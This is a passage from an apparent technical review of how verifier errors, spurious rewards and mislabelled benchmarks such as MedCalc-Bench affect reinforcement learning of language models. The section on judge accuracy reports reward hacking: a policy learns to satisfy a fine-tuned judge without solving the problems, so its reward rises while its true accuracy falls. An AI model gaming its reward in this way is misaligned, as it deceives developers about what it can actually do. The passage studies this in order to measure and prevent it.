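*TinyV* found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses to problems from the Big-Math collection were correct. Most often, these had been rejected because the response and the label differed in wording, formatting or notation. The percentage is much higher than the other estimates, but it is a share of rejected responses, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that were rejected. The researchers had sampled four responses to each of about 250,000 problems. If the checker accepted most of the remaining 770,000 or so, it rejected about a tenth of the correct responses, which is in line with the other estimates.

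Language models used as judges tend to err in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong answers. On the MATH-500 test, a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, according to figures that Gupta and Joshi take from Cai and colleagues. J was 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

Unit tests, too, usually err by accepting wrong answers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled programs from an untrained model and found that about 15% of those that passed the original MBPP tests failed a much larger set of tests. But the type of verifier does not determine whether it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a language model wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference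 solution.

### Repairing false negatives

*TinyV* tests a second verifier, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, that rechecks every answer the rule-based checker rejects. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions. According to language models that re-examined the verdicts, about 20% of rollouts during training were false negatives. Early on, the rule-based checker found no correct rollout for half of the questions, although only 35% had none. The policy therefore learned nothing from 15% of the questions, even though it had answered each of them correctly at least once.

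Rechecking raised average accuracy over four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 6% overhead in training. Most of this gain came from HardVerify-Math, a test the researchers assembled from 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points, respectively.

The comparison is biased in both directions. The researchers chose training questions on which the checker had made false negatives, which should enlarge the benefit. On the three other tests, they graded answers with the same rule-based checker used to train the baseline models. Those models had learned to write answers in forms that this checker accepts, so the grading may have hidden part of the gain. As described earlier, Cai and colleagues used TinyV in much the same way and found lower accuracy on three of four models.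 Repairing false negatives seems to help mainly on questions whose answers can take many forms.

### When a more accurate judge gives a worse model

*From Accuracy to Robustness* used a similar arrangement with several judges. In each run, Qwen2.5-7B trained on rewards from the Hugging Face checker, used either alone or with a language model that rechecked the rejected answers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each run's best checkpoint. The mathematics scores are averages over six tests, and the science score is for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level questions. A dash means the researchers report no such run.

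| Source of the reward | Mathematics (DeepscaleR) | Mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | Science (WebInstruct-Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and an off-the-shelf judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and general-verifier, an existing checking model | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and a judge the researchers fine-tuned | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

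The fine-tuned judge was the off-the-shelf judge with extra training in checking answers. On a fixed set of responses that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, compared with 49% for the original, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But training with it produced a worse policy. After about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, the reward rose sharply while accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell, because the policy had learned to satisfy the judge without solving the problems. The same happened on the other two training sets, and in science the resulting model scored below the untrained one.

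Accuracy on a fixed set of responses therefore failed to predict which judge would work best. General-verifier recognised 86% of the correct answers in that set, far more than the off-the-shelf judge, but the resulting policies scored almost the same. Such a set contains the responses that a model gives before it has adapted to the judge. (This also applies to GPT-4o. The researchers confirmed that it agreed with human annotators on ordinary responses, which does not establish that it would judge the later, unusual ones equally well.)

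In a further run, the researchers used a judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and it did not fail in this way. The rewards it gave stayed within 0.4 points of GPT-4o's throughout training.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Weak unit tests might do similar damage, because they accept the same wrong program every time. Zhang tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in writing before the data existed. Zhang used GRPO to train two groups of models on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 additional tests per task. Each group consisted of five 400-step runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with different seeds.

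Average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On 292 new tasks, which Zhang graded with the additional tests, the models trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand that any loss below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the whole interval is below that limit.

However, the limit is large compared with the gains from training. Both groups improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and by less on the other new tasks. The interval allows a loss of 0.7 points, about a quarter of the larger gain. The experiment rules out serious damage, but it could not have detected a moderate reduction in the gains.

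The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed about the same, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth, though one of them had too little data to rule it out. The models already produced the same wrong outputs before training. On the task with the most persistent errors, Zhang confirmed 55 wrong programs, and no two were the same.

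This may be why the policy did not exploit the errors. The word "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic question, so what the policy learned on one question carried over to the rest, but a gap in the tests for one programming task does not help on another. Unlike a wrong reference label, these tests also still reward correct programs. When a group contains both correct and wrongly accepted programs, both receive the same advantage, so the update favours neither. In about 12% of the groups with any rewarded program, every rewarded program was a false positive, so those updates did favour wrong code.

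The additional tests were also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a rewarded program failed them and confirmed that the program was wrong in only 48%. Many of the other programs were correct but failed because a test was faulty or an input was invalid. Part of the 8.37-point difference in reward therefore comes from the stricter tests rejecting correct programs.

A check that took little compute showed, before training, where the false positives would occur. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated the share of passing programs that failed the additional tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that went to false positives during training. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the rewards that went to false positives.

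### Whether an error's structure matters more than its rate

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the structure of the errors, mainly whether the policy can learn to produce them, determines how they affect training, while the error rate determines how large that effect is. Accuracy may plateau or collapse if the policy can learn to produce the error. Otherwise, learning slows down, or accuracy declines gradually as the error rate increases.

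The arithmetic experiments support this strongly because they vary only the structure. The evidence from real verifiers is more limited. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The central distinction is also partly circular, because Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it, and with a real verifier, developers usually discover this only by training.

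Even then, a single run may mislead. In one study, training with the same model judge collapsed in five of ten seeds, so chance seems to have determined whether the policy found the judge's weakness. The judge's error rate also matters. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

A real verifier's error rate also depends on which model's responses it is checking. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of accuracy alongside the reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a check of this kind on 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint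 showed that the rising reward was false.

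## Why some models improve when the rewards are random or wrong

If a coin toss decides every reward, J is 0 and the average GRPO update should be zero. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *Spurious Rewards*. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points after 300 steps, compared with 29.1 points with correct labels. This result is the strongest evidence that labels matter little, but researchers still disagree about what caused the gain.

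### Where the gains appear and where they fade

Shao and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. The untrained model scored 49.4%. They compared six rewards:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | matching the reference label | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | matching the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
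| One example | matching the correct label of a single question, used throughout | 26.0 |
| Incorrect labels | matching the majority answer, on questions where it was judged wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, rather than 50%. At 0.1%, only about one of the 1,024 rollouts in a batch receives a reward.

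Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with incorrect labels and format rewards, but did not clearly improve with random rewards. Lv and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B also failed to learn at a J of 0. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random or incorrect rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct labels.

Random rewards and incorrect labels also helped less on a newer test. On AIME 2024, each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, compared with 15.3 for correct labels. On AIME 2025, which came out after the model, rewards other than correct labels changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct labels did clearly better. Each exam has only 30 questions, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

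### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy.) During training with random rewards, the share of responses with code eventually rose to 95.6%.

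At step 150, the model that Shao and colleagues trained on random rewards scored 65.0%, answering 78 more of the 500 questions correctly than before training. About 64 of those 78 (calculated from their figures) came from questions on which the model had switched from ordinary language to code. On questions where it used code both before and after, its accuracy fell by about 3 points. So the model had improved by that step mostly by using code, which it could already do, on more questions.

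Experiments that prompted or rewarded the use of Python support this account. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each response with a sentence announcing a Python solution, its score rose by 15.0 points. The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding every response that contained the word "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although the same rule made two other models collapse in the arithmetic experiments of the previous section. Conditional advantage could explain the improvement, since this model's better answers tend to include code. But code does not explain all the gains. When responses with "python" could no longer earn a reward, the gain from the format reward disappeared, while the gain on MATH-500 from incorrect labels remained.

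None of this explains why random rewards would make a habit more common. Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the cause. They make eight updates with each batch of rollouts, so a token's probability can drift past the clipping limits. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often and equally hard, so the pushes cancel within the limits. Beyond the limits, clipping removes the pushes that would move the probability further out, and the remaining ones pull it back.

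The clipping limits are 20% below and above a token's old probability, so a token that started at 85% has limits of 68% and 102%. Its probability can never reach the upper limit, so clipping can only pull it back up. A token at 2% has limits of 1.6% and 2.4%, and clipping restrains it in both directions. Over many updates, this asymmetry should favour what the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues first offered this as a conjecture, but they present it as the explanation in the abstract of their 2026 revision.

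They tested the idea by switching clipping off in three ways, none of which gave a reliable improvement. Two made one update per batch instead of eight, so those runs also trained much less. The third deleted the clip from the code. Its results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy, so clipping cannot be necessary for a gain, though it might make one more likely.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison with nearly the same settings and found the opposite. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes declined. They suggest that the results may differ because only they instructed the model to box its answer, but the default prompt listed by Shao and colleagues includes the same instruction.

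Chen and colleagues also calculate that clipping contributes little. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they estimate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. But under random rewards, the unclipped part changes direction from one rollout to the next and largely averages out, while a correction with a constant direction accumulates. A drift one seventeenth the size of the random fluctuations would exceed their combined effect after about 300 independent rollouts (17 squared), far fewer than a training run uses. One seventeenth is the most the estimate allows, and the true drift could be much smaller, so the calculation is weak evidence either way. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence against clipping as the explanation.

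### Whether the model had already seen the questions

MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its questions and solutions are on the public web. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, by showing models only the beginning of each question. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B correctly filled in the rest of the question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7.

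Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 20% of the 2024 AIME questions, but none from the 2025 AIME or from a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, another math test. The gains from random rewards were smaller on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 AIME.

This shows that the model could recall many of the questions. To test whether random rewards work by prompting recall, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with at most marginal gains with random rewards, and collapsed with inverted rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

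However, the experiment changed more than contamination. It also used different training questions and a different correct reward, which gave partial credit for answers close to the right one because the model seldom produced a long decimal exactly. The random reward was still 0 or 1. Long calculations are also hard for this model, so the same failure would also be expected if random rewards help only models that are already good at a task.

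Contamination and clipping are largely compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues themselves argue that memorised answers consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping then favours. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of what changes inside the model, also attributes the effect to memorisation shortcuts.

A simpler problem is that the starting score of 49.4% understated the untrained model's ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's chat template, the standard text placed around a question, sharply reduces the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restores the accuracy it has without the template. Shao and colleagues' own tests of prompts support this. The untrained model scored 55.8% to 63.2% with three ordinary alternatives to the default prompt, and 68.8% with a paragraph of irrelevant Latin placeholder text. That is close to the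 70.8% it reached after training on random rewards.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. They argue that a model whose reasoning has supposedly improved should at least beat the untrained model when that model is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

### Whether strong models gain from any reward

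Chen and colleagues propose that a model gains from random rewards if it is already good at the training task. Their main evidence is that a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 improved with random rewards, although ordinary Llama models get worse. In one run without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from the Qwen team, also improved when trained on past AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving on the same problems.

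Chen and colleagues take the Llama result as proof that contamination is not needed, but they also write in one sentence that both this model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Unless that sentence is a mistake, the result cannot rule out recall.

Their theory measures how much of the training signal random rewards destroy. Suppose n of G rollouts are correct. With perfect rewards, the correct rollouts' rewards exceed the group mean by a total of

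n(G − n) / G

and this total is the signal in their favour. Random rewards reduce it by an amount that averages n(G − n)/G and has a variance of a quarter of that. In a group of 16, the average loss is 4 with 8 correct rollouts but only 1.75 with 14, so a strong model loses less and its accuracy fluctuates less.

On average, random rewards remove the whole signal that favours correct answers, however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetric, so a weak model with 2 correct rollouts out of 16 loses the same 1.75 as a strong model with 14. The theory can explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less than one that is right half of the time, but the improvement must have another cause.

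*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rollouts alone decide the outcome. It compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training had begun on a more selective, task-focused mixture. Both versions trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 repetitions. With rollouts from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With rollouts from the later version, they gained 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively.

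Both versions trained on the same wrongly rewarded responses, so the number of such responses cannot explain the difference. The problems were synthetic, so memorised test questions cannot explain it either. Mao and colleagues conclude that models differ in "reachability", meaning how far additional training can take them from their current state.

Another experiment replaced every training question with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Neither version gave the model a question to answer, so the training can only have changed how the model approaches mathematics problems in general.

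The average gains are much smaller than those of the best runs. In one group of 16 runs, one model reached 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Picking the best run by accuracy also requires correct labels, which reintroduces the information that the random reward left out. A model that starts at 13.5% has far more room to rise than to fall, so random changes to the model could produce an average gain. Reachability describes how the two versions differ but does not explain why.

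The most plausible explanation combines parts of all these accounts. Random updates make a model switch between ways of answering it already has, such as writing code, boxing the answer or recalling a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a poorly suited prompt, so many of these changes helped. It is still unclear why they help so consistently in some experiments. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards, used with shorter responses and a lower learning rate, brought no consistent improvement. Gupta and Joshi also consider the question open, because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

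### Random rewards, random labels and incorrect labels

Random rewards and random labels had opposite effects on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model improved with random rewards but ended well below its untrained accuracy when Zhu and Kang used random integers as labels.

GRPO's normalisation offers a possible explanation. With random rewards, every rollout has the same expected advantage, zero. With a random label, all rollouts that give the same answer succeed or fail together. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts give the correct answer, the other four give four different wrong ones, and the label happens to match one of these five answers. If it matches the correct answer, each of the 12 rollouts gets an advantage of +0.58. If it matches a wrong one, that single rollout gets +3.87 and each correct rollout gets −0.26. Each of the five answers is equally likely to be the label, so the average advantage is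 −0.09 for a correct rollout and +0.27 for a wrong one. Random labels therefore push the policy away from its most common answer, which is often the right one. (Without the division by the standard deviation, both averages would be zero.)

Incorrect labels are a different case, because they are answers that the model itself is likely to give. Shao and colleagues suggest that many are close to the truth and so reward largely sound reasoning. They also suggest that the labels work as a format reward, since a response must contain a readable answer to match any of them. Zhu and Kang found that some of the labels were in fact correct. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on these labels led to a MATH-500 score 5.0 points lower than training on correct ones. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct labels, the gap was 9.0 points.

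### The controls that a label-noise experiment needs

A model can gain more than 20 points from rewards that contain no information, so a gain over the untrained model does not show that the labels taught it anything. Nor does it help to report how much of the gain survives when the labels are wrong, because the answer depends on the baseline. The table recalculates Shao and colleagues' MATH-500 results for four baselines:

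| Baseline | Baseline score (%) | Correct labels add (points) | Incorrect labels add (points) | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 49.4 | 29.1 | 24.1 | 83% |
| Format reward | 63.2 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 67% |
| Untrained, placeholder text | 68.8 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 48% |
| Random reward | 70.8 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 35% |

The gap between correct and incorrect labels is 5.0 points in every row. The incorrect labels seem to do almost as well as the correct ones when gains are measured from the untrained model with its default prompt, but they lose about two thirds of the benefit when gains are measured from the random-reward run. A sound experiment therefore needs a run with random rewards and a run with format rewards, both with the same number of steps and the same clipping as the other runs. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as diagnostic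 controls. The experiment also needs the untrained model's score with a prompt that suits it.

The choice of model can also hide the effect of labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, hardly improved with any reward, including correct labels, so every level of label error would look harmless on such a model. Llama and OLMo models are more informative because correct labels often help them where random rewards do not. Results from several model families would show whether an apparent tolerance of wrong labels comes from the training method or is specific to one model.

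Gupta and Joshi warn that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful. Newly written or generated questions avoid this problem, but the model must be able to solve some of them before training, or it may learn little even from correct labels. Random-reward runs also vary so much that each condition needs several seeds, and the comparison should use the average across seeds at a training step chosen in advance.

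## One medical benchmark, audited and then used for training

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, measured how one set of label errors affects both scores and training. They audited MedCalc-Bench, a collection of medical calculation questions that researchers use to grade models and, increasingly, to train them. They recomputed the labels, regraded existing models, and trained two copies of a model, one on the old labels and one on the new. The errors had occurred naturally, and physicians worked out some of the answers themselves.

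### How the benchmark got its labels

Each question pairs a patient's case notes with a request for a medical score. Ye and colleagues illustrate the task with LACE, a score for the risk that a patient will die or return to hospital unexpectedly soon after discharge. The letters stand for length of stay, acuity of admission, comorbidity and emergency visits. In their example, a 72-year-old man comes to the emergency department with worsening heart failure. His four-day stay adds 4 points and his emergency admission adds 3. His value of 2 on the Charlson index, a measure of a patient's other illnesses, adds 2 points, and his two emergency department visits in the previous five months add another 2, for a score of 11.

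A doctor does this in two steps, finding the relevant facts in the notes and then applying the rule. MedCalc-Bench automated both steps in 2024. It used GPT-4 to extract the facts from some 11,100 patient notes in published medical papers, and 55 Python scripts, one for each type of score, to turn the facts into labels. Of the resulting questions, 1,047 were set aside as a test set and reviewed by hand. The verifier accepts a number within 5% of the label, which leaves no room for error on a small whole number like 11. A reader who also counted the man's current visit would get 12 and score 0.

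Both steps introduced errors. One question asks for a patient's anion gap, a measure of excess acid in the blood, corrected for albumin, a blood protein. The notes never mention albumin, and GPT-4 seems to have used the haemoglobin value, 17.1, which is physiologically impossible for albumin. The uncorrected gap is 30, and correcting it with this value subtracts 32.75, so the label is −2.75. In another case, the facts were right, but the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's level of consciousness, counted one of them twice.

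Some questions have no sensible answer. One asks for a patient's sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The script applied the correction formula anyway and produced 139.392.

### The audit

Ye and colleagues first had a language model check each test question together with its label, the extracted facts and the worked solution, five times per question. The model flagged 279 labels (26.6%) in at least four of the five runs, and these covered 40 of the 55 types of score. A physician on the team reviewed seven of the flagged labels and agreed with the model on all of them. This is weak evidence, because the physician chose the seven and saw the model's reasoning before judging.

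In the second phase, the researchers gave an agent built on Google's Gemini the notes and the question but not the label. The agent could search the web and run code to compute an answer, or it could reply "unknown". The researchers again used five runs and kept an answer only if most of the runs agreed, which gave them new labels for 887 of the 1,047 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the original label by more than 5%, and another 66 were "unknown" where the original label was a number. These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues regard the similar totals from the two phases as a sanity check, though the two phases could flag similar numbers of questions without flagging the same ones.

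Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of these 286 disputed questions in a single-blind review. The physicians' answers matched the new labels on 37 questions (74%) and the original labels on 10 (20%). By a symmetric measure of percentage error, the new labels were off by 20.1% on average and the original labels by 72.7%.

### How many labels were wrong

The two methods disagree on 286 labels, or 27.3% of the test set. Physicians checked a small sample of these and sided with the original label in a fifth of the cases. If that rate holds for all 286, about 229 original labels are wrong, or 22% of the test set, with a range of roughly 18% to 24% because the sample is small. Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27.3% of the test labels are probably wrong or belong to questions whose answers nobody can compute, but that figure includes every disputed label.

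The true share could be higher. This calculation counts the 160 questions without a new label as correctly labelled, although the agent's runs probably disagreed on them because they are hard. The comparison with the physicians also counted answers that were one point off as agreement for whole-number scores below 20, so some of the ten original labels that passed may be slightly wrong. However, Ye and colleagues mention another team that dropped only 10.3% of the test questions after its clinician review.

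The new labels contain errors too. They differed from the physicians' judgments on 26% of the disputed questions the physicians checked. That would mean about 74 of the 887 labels, or 8%, are wrong, even if all the undisputed ones are right.

Many questions have no single correct answer. A patient's notes may cover several weeks, with no indication of which day the score is for. Rules also change. To convert a daily dose of 70 mg of methadone to the equivalent dose of morphine, older US guidance multiplies by 12, giving 840 mg, while current guidance multiplies by 4.7, giving 329 mg. Some states still publish the older factor. Only one physician answered each question, so the study cannot show how often physicians would have disagreed with each other.

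### Errors in the calculators

In a separate audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) compared all 55 scripts with their clinical sources and found more than 20 errors. The script for the Charlson index never adds points for liver disease because of the misspelling "liver_diease". A script for insulin resistance multiplies in a unit conversion where it should divide. Not all of the listed errors are mistakes in the same sense; replacing one version of a liver score with its successor, for example, updates a convention.

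Errors in scripts may matter more in training than GPT-4's misreadings. The mix-up of haemoglobin and albumin affects one patient, and a policy would rarely answer −2.75, so such a label would usually be inactive. The misspelling affects every patient with liver disease whose Charlson index the benchmark asks for. A policy that overlooks liver disease is rewarded for each of these patients, and what it learns from one applies to the next.

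Krohn-Grimberghe also tested how much a model's score rises when the prompt includes the benchmark's own specification of the relevant calculator. This experiment used MedCalc-Bench-Verified, a later version with 1,100 questions. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, scored 51.9% with the usual prompt and 81.5% with the specification added. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes the gain of about 30 points to formulas that the model could not recall. But some of the gain may come from following the benchmark's conventions, right or wrong, because the specification also shows which version of a formula the benchmark uses and may repeat mistakes in the script.

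GLM-4.6V still missed 198 questions when given additional guidance on reading the notes. GPT-5.2, with search and tools, solved 140 of them. Krohn-Grimberghe traced 19 of the remaining 58 failures to wrong labels or faulty evaluation and judged 10 others ambiguous. Ten of the 19 occurred because two variable names did not match in the script for APACHE-II, a score for patients in intensive care, so chronic illness added no points. These errors remained in a version whose name suggests it had been checked. Nineteen is a minimum because the count covers only questions that both models failed, and a model that follows a faulty specification will match the faulty label and be marked correct.

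### The same models, graded twice

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues graded four frontier models on the 887 questions that have both an original and a new label. The models could search the web and run code. They scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the original labels, 16 to 23 points lower than on the new ones. The same responses were graded against both sets of labels, so the labels account for the whole difference.

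The old and new labels agree on 601 of the 887 questions. A model that matched every new label would score about 68% on the old ones, and all four models were within six points of that score. A model could score much higher only by reproducing errors in the old labels. A developer using those labels could easily have concluded that the best models still fail a third of these calculations.

The new labels may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the models used the same kinds of tool as the agent that produced the labels and may make some of the same mistakes. Still, a drop of 16 to 23 points means that on the disputed questions, the models' rate of agreement with the new labels was 50 to 71 points higher than with the old ones. For the physicians, the difference was 54 points, so the models did not favour the new labels much more than the physicians did.

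Scores on this benchmark also depend on which version the evaluator used, and evaluators don't always report it. In January 2026, Anthropic reported 47.9% for its model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without naming the version. Ye and colleagues ran both models and measured 50.7% and 62.6% on the original release, and 65.3% and 80.5% on version 1.2, which the benchmark's creators posted in November 2025. They infer that Anthropic probably used the original release. The higher scores on version 1.2 do not measure the effect of label errors alone, because that version replaced about 70% of the test questions and annotations.

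### Training on the old and the new labels

Ye and colleagues applied the second phase of their audit to 5,183 training questions and obtained new labels for 4,593 of them. They then used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-8B on those 4,593 questions. One copy was rewarded for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. The two runs were otherwise identical, including the order of the questions. Each update used 256 questions with eight rollouts each, and the runs lasted about 300 steps, or about 17 passes through the data. They used a weak KL penalty (β of 0.001) and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation.

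The researchers tested both models in several ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where it shows a range, they sampled responses at two settings.

| Test | Graded against | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed questions | physicians' answers | 38.4 | 51.9 | 13.5 |
| 887 test questions | new labels | 62.6 | 71.4 | 8.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench v1.2 | its own labels | 62.9–63.0 | 63.1–64.1 | 0.2–1.1 |
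| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | its own labels | 61.6–62.3 | 63.0–64.2 | 1.4–1.9 |
| MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam | its own labels | 78.2 | 78.4–79.2 | 0.2–1.0 |

The first row is the best evidence that the labels affected what the model learned, because the physicians' answers are independent of both sets of labels. Before training, the model answered 28% of these 50 questions correctly. Training on the original labels raised that to 38.4%, even though those labels agree with the physicians on only 20% of the questions. The model must therefore have learned something from correct labels on other questions, as Yang and colleagues' account of mislabelled problems would predict. But because of the errors, it improved less than half as much as it did with the new labels.

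The 13.5-point gap was measured on 50 of the 286 questions on which the old and new labels disagree, where the choice of labels should matter most, so it is not an estimate of the loss on the whole benchmark. If the gap were 13.5 points on all 286 and zero on the rest, it would average 4.4 points over the 887. That may be too low, since better labels could also help on undisputed questions, but it is only half of the 8.7 points that the researchers measured with the new labels.

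### How certain the 13.5 points are

The 95% interval for this gap, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is misleadingly narrow. Ye and colleagues tested each model every five steps and reported its mean accuracy over steps 205 to 300, with an interval of 50.5% to 53.3% for the model trained on new labels and 36.7% to 39.9% for the other. The interval for the gap comes from subtracting opposite ends of these two intervals (50.5 − 39.9 = 10.6 and 53.3 − 36.7 = 16.6), so it describes how much accuracy fluctuated between checkpoints of a single pair of runs. Checkpoints five steps apart are nearly the same model, and they all answered the same 50 questions.

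The interval does not reflect the choice of questions, and a gap of 13.5 points on 50 questions amounts to fewer than seven questions. (A later section calculates the sampling error of such small tests.) It also does not reflect differences between seeds, because each model had only one main run. However, the researchers repeated the comparison with nine combinations of learning rate and KL penalty, and the model trained on new labels did better every time. Luck with one seed is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the effect, though these comparisons used the 887 questions and share that test's weakness.

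### A test from the same source as the training labels

The weakness is that the 887 test labels come from the same procedure as the new training labels. If the Gemini agent tends to use a certain version of a formula, or to take values from a patient's first day in hospital, a model trained on its labels learns that habit and gains points for it on the test. The model trained on the original labels learned other habits and loses points for them, even where both habits are defensible. Zhu and Kang's database trial has a similar problem. In Krohn-Grimberghe's experiment, stating the conventions along with the formulas raised a model's score by about 30 points, which suggests that conventions can matter a lot on the medical benchmark.

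The clearest such difference is that about 5.7% of the new training labels are "unknown", whereas none of the original labels are. Suppose the question about albumin were in the training set, and two of eight rollouts answered "unknown" while the other six gave various numbers. A response earns 0.1 for a readable answer and another 0.9 for matching the label. With the new label, the two abstaining rollouts each earn 1 and the others 0.1, so the advantages are +0.675 and −0.225, and abstaining becomes more likely. With the original label of −2.75, all eight probably earn 0.1, so the policy learns nothing from the question. On other unanswerable questions, a guess may match the original label by chance, and the policy then learns to guess.

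In the test set, 66 of the 887 new labels are "unknown". If the model trained on new labels abstained on all of those 66 questions and the other model on none, abstention alone would account for 7.4 of the 8.7 points. Ye and colleagues do not report how often either model abstained, so we can't tell how much it actually contributed. Abstention could also explain a good part of the gap on the physicians' questions, because a random sample of 50 disputed questions would include about 12 whose new label is "unknown". Declining to answer is a real improvement, and valuable in medicine, where the physicians agreed that a question had no answer, but it is a different skill from calculating scores correctly.

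The results on later versions of MedCalc-Bench, which the benchmark's creators made without using Ye and colleagues' labels, make it harder to believe that the model became much better at calculation. On version 1.2, the gap was only 0.2 to 1.1 points, about the same as on MedQA, which does not test score calculation. Ye and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the limited ability of an 8-billion-parameter model to apply what it learned to other tasks. That may be true of MedQA, but the later versions contain the same kind of question as the training set. The new labels may instead have mostly taught abstention and conventions that earn no credit on these versions. The later versions' labels may also retain errors from the original scripts, as Krohn-Grimberghe found for the Verified version, and so give undeserved credit to the model trained on the original labels.

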